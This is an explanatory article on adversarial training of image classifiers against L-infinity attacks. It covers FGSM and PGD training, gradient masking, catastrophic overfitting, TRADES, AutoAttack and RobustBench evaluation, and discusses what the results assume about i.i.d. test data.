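# Adversarial training against L-infinity attacks, and what its results assume about the test data

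## What are L-infinity attacks and the i.i.d. assumption?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure tunes these parameters until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. Adversarial training is a version of that procedure in which a second program alters the example pictures to make the network err. Researchers turned to it because ordinary classifiers, including very accurate ones, fail badly on deliberately altered pictures. It is usually used to defend against L-infinity attacks, which may change every pixel of a picture, but each one only slightly. Researchers normally measure the success of adversarial training on altered copies of test pictures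 that come from the same source as the training pictures.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda and gave both versions to GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs. The pattern changed each number in the picture by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two versions, but GoogLeNet gave them different labels.

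Random noise of that size would have done very little, since its effects on the network mostly cancel out. The attacker's noise works because its small changes all push the output in the same direction. The simplest example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, the total shifts by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. For a small colour picture with 3,072 numbers and ε = 8/255, the total shifts by about 96m.

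Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. After they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range, the error rate was 99%. They argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same method to work. The attacker only needs the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error rises as each pixel changes.

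An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, defended this wide definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a keynote lecture. The input need not be a slightly altered copy of anything. He counted his own phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The attacker also need not succeed. If only successful attempts counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare defences. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term more narrowly, describing adversarial examples as modified test samples that resemble the originals.

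### The L-infinity ball

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each number runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the L-infinity distance between them is the largest single change anywhere in the list:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

The L-infinity ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε. An L-infinity attack begins with an unaltered image, the starting image, and searches the ball around it for an image that the classifier gets wrong. The distance depends only on the largest change to any value, so changing one value by 8/255 gives the same distance as changing all of them by 8/255.

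Two datasets recur in this work. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public league table of defences, fixed ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A radius of 8/255 lets a colour value of 128 become anything from 120 to 136, a change of about 3% of the full range in either direction. Even if values may move only in whole steps, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, so the ball can contain roughly 10 to the power 3,780 different pictures.

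Real attackers have no reason to stay inside such a ball, but researchers study it because labels are scarce. To score a classifier on arbitrary pictures, they would need the right answer for each one, and for that they depend on human labellers, who are slow and expensive. If the starting image shows a frog and ε is small enough, every picture in the ball also shows a frog, so a program can mark the classifier's answers without asking anybody. Goodfellow and his co-authors had already described this method in 2014 as a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

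On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, because a larger ball tests the classifier on more pictures. Goodfellow made this point in the lecture and called it a common misconception that the purpose is to keep the changes invisible.

Measurement can partly check whether the copied labels are right. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports a search of four image datasets for the closest pairs of pictures with different labels. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair of training pictures was 0.212 apart in L-infinity distance, and the closest such pair of a test picture and a training picture was 0.220 apart. Two balls of radius 8/255 can overlap only if their centres are within about 0.063 of each other, so no CIFAR-10 picture falls under two conflicting labels. As Yang and colleagues acknowledged, closer pairs may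 exist among pictures outside the dataset, though they must be rare if none turned up in the test set.

### Why L-infinity and not L2

Other measures of distance are available. The most familiar is L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. Goodfellow's objection to it was that it copies labels badly, and he showed this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in 784 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. He compared random noise, which leaves a digit readable, with the closest pairs of different digits he could find. (He left out the 1s, because many of them look like 7s.)

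| Comparison | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| A 4 and the same 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair by L2 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair by L-infinity | 3.82 | 0.76 |

An L2 ball needs a radius of 4.8 to contain the noisy 4. Around some 4s, a ball of that size also contains a genuine 9, for which the copied label would be wrong. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 contains the noisy 4 but stops well short of the nearest 9. Intuitively, an L2 attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels to erase a stroke or draw a new one, while an L-infinity attacker cannot. Goodfellow applied this argument only to images. For detecting malicious software, he would have wanted changes to the code that preserve what the program does.

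### A game for basic research

Goodfellow called the norm ball (a ball under any such measure of distance) a "toy game" and said that researchers study it, as geneticists study the fruit fly, because it is clear and hard. He judged it "not relevant for most practical purposes" because real attacks will fall outside the ball, and gave the example of a physical stop sign that other researchers had altered so that a classifier would misread it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which Goodfellow co-wrote, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make changes that no human could detect, and found no compelling case.

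*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) offers a decent reply. It grants that the ball does not match real threats, but holds that a model which fails inside it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. Goodfellow also co-authored this paper, and the two positions are compatible. Success inside the ball is weaker evidence about a classifier than failure, because an attacker may use inputs outside the ball.

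### What the attacker knows, and who moves first

The ball defines what the attacker may change. A threat model also covers what the attacker wants and knows. Carlini and colleagues treated the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could show the defence's claims to be false. In the usual L-infinity threat model, the attacker wants any wrong label, which is a fairly easy goal. An intruder facing a face-recognition lock has a harder one, because the system must mistake the intruder for a particular person who has access.

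Researchers usually assume the attacker has white-box access, which means knowing the network's design, its parameters and any defence it uses, and so being able to compute the gradient exactly. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the network's internals and can at most submit images and see the answers. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it because it permits the strongest attacks. A defence that survives those should also survive weaker ones, but surviving weaker attacks does not show that it would survive stronger ones. Carlini and colleagues also appealed to Kerckhoffs' principle, an old security rule that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applied similar reasoning to computing time. A defence is not more robust merely because it takes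 ten times as long to attack.

White-box access also means that the defender moves first, because the attacker can't study the classifier until it is finished. This order makes the problem hard. If the attacker had to move first, without reference to the defender's network, any method of altering pictures would produce a fixed stream of them, and the defender could train on a sample and do well on the rest. Goodfellow's example was the text CAPTCHA, in which websites distorted text to keep programs out. The website, acting as the attacker, moved first, and programs have been able to read the distorted text since 2013. When the defender moves first, the altered pictures depend on the network's parameters, so retraining the network changes the attack. Gilmer and colleagues noted that many papers had not stated the order of play, and they suspected that more clarity would have prevented a round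 of defences that other researchers soon broke. Adversarial training builds the defender-first order into its objective by including an attack in every training step.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Two scores describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly whatever the attacker does inside the ball. For a classifier f and N test pictures xᵢ with true labels yᵢ:

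robust accuracy = (1/N) × the number of i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because its definition covers every allowed version of a test picture, and nobody can check 10 to the power 3,780 versions one at a time. Croce and colleagues pointed out that the exact calculation is intractable in general. Researchers instead run an attack and count how often it succeeds. If it finds an error near 400 of 1,000 test pictures, robust accuracy is at most 60%. It may be lower, because a better attack might have found errors near the other 600. Published scores are therefore upper bounds unless somebody has proved otherwise, and the true figure can be much lower. By mid-2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

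Robust accuracy is also an average over test pictures. The attacker picks the worst point in the ball centred on each picture, but cannot choose the pictures themselves.

### Independent and identically distributed

The test set in turn relies on the assumption that its examples are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Machine learning researchers made this assumption long before they worried about attackers, and it has two separate parts.

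"Identically distributed" means that every picture, in training and in testing, comes from the same source with the same probabilities, so the test pictures are new to the classifier but of the same kind as the training pictures. CIFAR-10 comes close to this because its makers chose the test pictures at random from each class and left the rest for training. The condition can easily fail in ordinary use. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, give the example of a classifier that learns from one camera's pictures and then has to work with another's. Its accuracy may fall even though nobody has attacked it.

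"Independent" means that no picture's selection depends on which other pictures are in the set. Twenty photographs of one dog, taken within a second by holding down a phone's shutter button, are not independent. All twenty may be typical of the dog photographs the classifier trained on. But if the classifier gets the first one wrong, it will probably get most of the others wrong too, so the twenty results provide little more information than one.

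An attacker can violate the "identically distributed" part of the i.i.d. assumption by submitting kinds of pictures that the training set never contained, or the "independent" part by finding one picture that the model misclassifies and submitting it repeatedly.

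## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training alters each batch of pictures to raise the network's loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The loss measures how badly the network did on a picture. The usual one, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. It is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Training uses the loss instead of a count of errors because the count usually stays the same when the parameters change slightly, which leaves no gradient to follow.

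### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each picture with the largest loss anywhere in the ball around it:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where (x, y) comes from D

Here θ is all the model's parameters, x a picture, y its right label and L the loss. D is the probability distribution that pictures and labels come from, and E is the average over D. δ is the attacker's change to the picture, and the condition under the "max" keeps it inside the L-infinity ball of radius ε. The maximum is inside the minimum because the defender chooses θ before the attacker chooses δ.

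A small value of this objective would be a strong result. If the cross-entropy is below 0.69, the network gives the right label more than half of the probability. So if the largest loss in a picture's ball is below 0.69, no attack within that ball can fool the network, including attacks not yet invented.

The i.i.d. assumption enters through E. Nobody has D itself, only a finite training set, so in practice the average runs over m training pictures:

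(1/m) × the sum over i of [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The training average estimates the average over D only if the training pictures are independent draws from D. The test score estimates the same kind of average only if the test pictures are too. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) define robust error for a test picture drawn from the same distribution as the training set. They use separate symbols for the attacker's budget in training and at test time because the two can differ.

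### What training changes in a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum can be computed directly, without a search. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input number. The margin is y times the score, and it is positive when the classifier is right. The worst attack moves each input number by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which depends on y and the sign of that number's weight. Together, these changes lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

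We can compare two classifiers for CIFAR-10-sized images with ε = 8/255. One spreads small weights over all 3,072 input values, and the other puts larger weights on only 100 of them.

| | 3,072 weights of size 0.01 | 100 weights of size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the weights | 30.72 | 5 |
| Fall in margin under the worst attack | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Typical shift when each number moves by 8/255 in a random direction | 0.017 | 0.016 |

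Random noise affects both classifiers about equally, but the attack reduces the spread-out classifier's margin six times as much as the other's. If a picture has a margin of 0.5 under each, the attacker can flip the spread-out classifier's label but not the other's.

This gives a rough rule for which pixels the classifier still uses after adversarial training. Suppose a pixel's value favors the correct class by μ on average, so that a weight of size |w| on it adds |w|μ to the average margin. The attacker subtracts |w|ε. If μ is smaller than ε, the pixel lowers the average margin under attack, so adversarial training tends to shrink its weight. Without an attacker, the same pixel is weak but useful evidence, so the classifier may well lose some clean accuracy when it stops using such pixels.

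Goodfellow and colleagues derived the training loss for this case, log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)). It resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. Adversarial training instead puts the penalty inside the exponential, so once the margin is much larger than ε‖w‖₁, the loss is close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect. Weight decay keeps pushing the weights down regardless of the margin. For a network on MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong and left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training images.

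Something similar can happen in deep networks. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters (small patterns of weights that slide across the picture), each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter rescales the picture and sets everything below a threshold to zero. A dark pixel well below the threshold therefore gives the same output before and after the attack. The researchers tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but an attack fooled it on every test picture. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had more success with a simple version of the same idea. They rounded MNIST pixels to black or white and got robustness comparable to that of adversarial training without using it. MNIST digits are already nearly black and white, so neither result is much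 of a guide to colour photographs.

### The single-step sign attack

In a deep network nobody can write down the worst δ, so the training program has to search for a bad one. The cheapest search treats the network as if it were linear near x. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL and moves each pixel value by the full ε in that direction. For a linear classifier, this is the strongest attack possible within the L-infinity limit ε.

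Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean loss and FGSM loss, recomputing the FGSM pictures from the current parameters throughout training. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this cut the error rate on FGSM pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on pictures with random noise of the same size still got 86.2% or 90.4% of the FGSM pictures wrong, depending on the type of noise. So the direction of the changes matters, and training on random points from the ball does very little. The adversarially trained network also made slightly fewer errors on clean digits (0.84%, against 0.94% without adversarial training).

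Each update in this method needs only one extra pass through the network and back, to get the pixel gradient. *Fast is better than free* (2020) counts one epoch (a full run through the training set) as taking the same computation as two ordinary epochs. The weak point of the MNIST result is that the test used the same single-step attack as the training.

### Multi-step training with PGD

Mądry and colleagues used a stronger search, projected gradient descent (PGD). One training update goes as follows.

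1. Pick a random point in the ball around each picture in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Return any value that has left the ball to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting pictures.

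The attack on CIFAR-10 took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack on MNIST took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a CIFAR-10 colour value is 128 and its random start is 125. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 127, 129, 131, 133 and 135, and then to 137, which the projection brings back to the limit of 136. But the gradient may change sign along the way because all the other pixels have changed too, and the value then moves back down. FGSM can't make this correction because it computes the gradient only once.

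They also dropped the clean half of the mix and trained on the altered pictures alone.

Adversarial training is slow because every step of the attack needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote that it is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculated that an update with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one.

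PGD may not find the maximum, because the loss inside the ball has many separate peaks and a gradient method can get stuck on a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five test pictures per dataset. The runs for each picture ended at different points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that the experiment doesn't rule out isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely reach.

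Training against a strong attack also requires a larger network. In one set of experiments, the smallest networks trained against PGD gave the same label to every picture, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

### Why the attack's gradient can train the network

A parameter update lowers the loss on one altered picture, but afterwards a different picture may be the worst in the ball, so it isn't obvious that the update lowers the worst-case loss. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in 2014. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent doesn't account for how the attack will change with the parameters.

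Mądry and colleagues answered with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967. Suppose that the loss varies smoothly with the parameters, and that a single change δ* gives the largest loss in the ball. Then

∇θ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The right-hand side treats δ* as fixed. Intuitively, the worst-case loss is nearly equal to the loss at δ* when the parameters are close to their current values. A small update does change the attacker's best perturbation, but this change affects the loss far less than the update itself does. The training program can therefore ignore the change, provided it has found the true worst-case perturbation.

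The argument is only approximate for neural networks, for several reasons. The least serious is that common network components make the loss non-smooth at some points, but training almost never lands exactly on one.

A bigger difficulty is that PGD finds a local peak, which may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues argued that the theorem still holds for a smaller region around that peak, so the update makes the network safer there. This is a weaker claim, because the loss may rise elsewhere in the ball. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an inexact inner solution can give a useless update direction, and constructs a case in which the direction is zero and training stops.

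When two altered pictures tie for the highest loss, an update computed from only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose pictures A and B both have a loss of 2.0. An update computed from A alone might lower A's loss to 1.8 but raise B's to 2.1, even though some other update would have lowered both. Mądry and colleagues had claimed in an appendix that any one of the tied pictures gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows that a step along the gradient raises that loss, but when there are ties it doesn't follow that the opposite step lowers it. Latorre and colleagues made this objection in 2023, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports, and proposed computing the update from several high-loss pictures at once.

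The case for the method is mostly empirical. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on images generated by PGD fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly says that the theorem does not strictly apply but that training seems to work, at least against the type of attack used in training. The falling loss is a limited check because it was measured on images that PGD produced, so it would not reveal any peaks in the loss that PGD missed.

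### Gradient masking

The approximation can fail completely with a single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with ε = 8/255, and measured its test accuracy.

| Training | Clean pictures | FGSM pictures | PGD pictures (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| With FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| With PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% |

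The network trained with FGSM looks almost invulnerable to FGSM but has no robustness to PGD. Its 95.1% accuracy on FGSM pictures is suspect because it is higher than its accuracy on clean ones, and an attack should make pictures harder to classify. Mądry and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to "label leaking", in which FGSM produces such a restricted set of altered pictures that the network can learn to recognise them.

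Tramèr and colleagues explained why training ends up there. Single-step training minimizes the loss on the FGSM picture, and that loss can be low for two different reasons. The network can be robust, so that no picture in the ball has a high loss. Or the loss can curve so sharply near each training picture that the gradient there points in a poor direction for the attack, leaving the FGSM picture harmless while pictures with much higher loss remain in the ball. Both outcomes satisfy the objective equally well. The parameters affect the strength of the attack as well as the network's outputs on the attacked pictures, so training can lower the loss by making the attack weaker.

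Researchers call this gradient masking. The bad pictures still exist, but an attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, using a close relative of FGSM that steps towards the label to which the network gives the lowest probability. They compared the direction of the single-step change with that of a multi-step attack, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 after single-step training. The gradients also grew, from an average size of 0.10 before adversarial training to 0.17 after.

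Transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes the altered pictures on one network and submits them to another, gave a more practical sign of trouble. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 26.6% on single-step pictures computed on itself, and 36.3% on those computed on a different, undefended network. An attacker with full knowledge of the network should do at least as well as one without it, so the lower error rate was due to a weak attack rather than a good defence.

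Ensemble adversarial training adds altered images from other, already trained networks to the training set. The network being trained can't affect the strength of those images, so it can't reach a low loss by weakening them. This improved resistance to transferred attacks, as intended, but that is a more modest goal than white-box robustness, the goal of PGD training.

### The sudden collapse of single-step training

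Single-step training takes much less computation than PGD training, so researchers kept trying to fix it. *Fast is better than free* found that starting FGSM from a random point in the ball, instead of from the picture itself, is often enough to make the trained network about as robust to PGD as one trained with PGD.

The repair doesn't always last. In some runs robustness to PGD grows normally for many epochs and then disappears almost at once, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) records a run of plain FGSM training in which accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The network went on resisting FGSM throughout, so the training log looked fine. Anyone who uses single-step training therefore has to run a multi-step attack on held-out pictures from time to time. (Multi-step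 training has a slower problem of its own, robust overfitting, in which robustness on test pictures declines as training continues.)

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) showed that the random start fails at larger radii. At ε = 16/255, it gave 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 30.65% for training with 10-step PGD. The paper also concluded that the random start helps because it makes the total change shorter, and that the variety it adds to the training pictures is not crucial. Plain FGSM moves every number in a picture by the full ε, which for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a straight-line (L2) distance of about 1.74. With a random start, some of the movement cancels out, so the average distance is smaller. FGSM treats the loss as roughly linear, which is more accurate over short distances, so a shorter change makes the attack more reliable. This also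 explains why the random start stops working as ε grows.

Researchers still disagree about what triggers the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly beforehand, a few of the supposedly adversarial pictures have a lower loss than the originals, and that a penalty aimed at these cases can prevent the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data and the network learns to respond to that pattern instead of to the object in the picture. Here the FGSM noise is the planted pattern, which is consistent with the network in the table above that did better on FGSM pictures than on clean ones. The weight-drift paper argues that the network's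 parameters move in a direction that does not show up in the training loss. These accounts may be compatible, since each describes a way for the single-step loss to stay low while the worst-case loss rises.

Researchers have proposed many fixes. *SORA* (2026) groups earlier ones by strategy, such as using larger random noise or adapting the step size during training. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares the fast methods, still calls PGD training the de facto standard.

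### TRADES and the weight β

PGD training has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues supplied one with a method called TRADES. They began by splitting the robust error, the share of pictures for which the attacker can find a mistake:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong with no attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where its answer changes. The robust error is the sum of the two. If a classifier gets 15% of clean pictures wrong and an attacker can make it get another 25% wrong, its robust error is 40%.

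Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues gave an artificial example in which each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the right label alternates between stripes of width ε. The perfect classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half of the time, with or without an attacker, so it has a lower robust error than the perfect classifier.

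The example produces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness because the correct label changes inside the ball. Yang and colleagues measured the pictures in CIFAR-10 and found no such conflict. The example therefore proves that a trade-off can exist, but not that every possible classifier must face one on CIFAR-10.

TRADES gives each part of the error its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β × max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

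Here f(x) is the network's list of label probabilities for x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's output from its output on the clean picture, whether or not that original output was correct. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ. Later papers, such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), call it β and measure the gap between the two outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second term doesn't involve y, so it can also use unlabelled pictures.

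In other respects the algorithm is close to PGD training. For CIFAR-10 it took 10 steps of size 0.007 with ε = 0.031. The search can't begin at x, because the two outputs are identical there and the gradient is zero, so the algorithm first adds a little random noise.

Runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, show the effect of β. The attack at test time was 20-step PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
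|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that this was because classifying digits is an easier task. They recommended β values between 1 and 10.

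### The recipe today

The core of the method has hardly changed since 2017. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a new component to the network but still trains it with 10 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, using Mądry and colleagues' method, TRADES, or a third variant called MART.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the same 10 attack steps of 2/255 and TRADES with β = 5, and added two techniques from ordinary training. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters and uses it as the final network. Label smoothing trains the network to give the right label slightly less than full confidence.

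The larger change is that researchers now supplement CIFAR-10's training pictures with synthetic ones from generative models, which are programs that learn to produce new pictures resembling a given collection. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic pictures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise lists larger training sets and very high-quality synthetic pictures among the main recent sources of improvement. Quality here means how closely the synthetic pictures, as a collection, match the real ones. Adding more pictures helps less when their quality is poor. Most of the training average in the min-max objective is now taken over the generator's distribution instead of D, so it matters how closely that distribution matches the source of the test pictures.

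## How much robustness has it gained?

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the best robust accuracy has risen from 44% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues to about 75%. An ordinary network scores 0% on the same test. The best score reached 71% in 2023 and has risen only about four points since. These scores are comparable because researchers now measure them with the same attack. Researchers used to choose their own attacks, and many of the scores they reported were far too high.

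### AutoAttack

A network's robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under their own 7-step attack but only 44.04% on an early RobustBench leaderboard, which used a stronger attack. Its clean accuracy is almost the same in both tests, so the six-point difference comes from the attack.

The stronger attack is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks in turn, applying each one only to the pictures that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify.

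1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is PGD with a step size that the program adjusts by itself.
2. Auto-PGD with the "difference of logits ratio" uses a different loss. Logits are the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. This loss divides the gap between the right label's logit and a wrong label's by another gap between logits, so multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change it. With cross-entropy, the same multiplication can leave a confidently classified picture with almost no gradient to follow.
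3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. It succeeds if that change is within ε.
4. Square Attack makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that the second and third attacks in the suite are targeted. They aim at particular wrong labels, although any mistake counts as a success.

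AutoAttack has no settings for the user to choose. Croce and colleagues explain that an unsuitable step size or too few steps can make a network look more robust than it is. When they ran AutoAttack on published models, almost all scored lower than in their original papers.

Some defences turned out to give almost no protection. On the RobustBench leaderboard of late 2020, four networks from papers proposing defences had between 0.00% and 1.35% robust accuracy, although they classified 89% to 94% of clean pictures correctly. The network from *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* scored 0.26%. The usual explanation for such a collapse is that the first attack had poor settings or the network masked its gradients.

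Designers who tried to break their own defences often missed weaknesses too. Several had used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, but Croce and colleagues cite later work that broke many of these defences with better adaptive attacks.

### The rules for admission to RobustBench

One standard attack can't judge every kind of classifier fairly. RobustBench therefore admits a model only if it meets three conditions:

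- Its gradients with respect to the picture are generally not zero. A network that first rounds the pixel values has a zero gradient almost everywhere, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.
- It always gives the same answer to the same picture. Random components make the gradients noisy, and they also blur the definition of robust accuracy, because the network may be right on one try and wrong on the next.
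- It doesn't solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies a picture. Computing a gradient through such a loop is very expensive or very difficult.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make the attack harder without making the network much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since a good defence of an excluded type can't appear on it. They preferred that risk to listing scores that might be drastically too high.

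The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. The software flags results that look unreliable, and outsiders may submit stronger attacks. If one finds more mistakes, the leaderboard shows the lower score as well. The difference can be tiny. The top network of early 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its designers added another attack.

### How far AutoAttack still overstates robustness

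The best recent check comes from Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They built combinations of attacks to rival AutoAttack, using 17 defended networks to choose the attacks and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 pictures per network. The largest combination used up to 12,000 passes through the network per picture, while AutoAttack averaged at most about 6,700 in the L-infinity tests.

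Against L-infinity defences, the rival was on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack on the 13 new networks. Across all 30 networks, it lowered AutoAttack's score by at most half a point. For L2 attacks, the rival's scores on the new networks were on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's, and one ImageNet network fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. So AutoAttack still overstates robustness to L2 attacks, but its L-infinity scores showed hardly any error in this experiment.

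The L-infinity scores may not be exact, because all the rival attacks follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that such attacks can't fairly judge a defence that masks its gradients. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* adds a little reassurance for some networks trained with single-step attacks. It reports that, on its own models, FAB and Square Attack found no mistakes that the two Auto-PGD attacks had missed.

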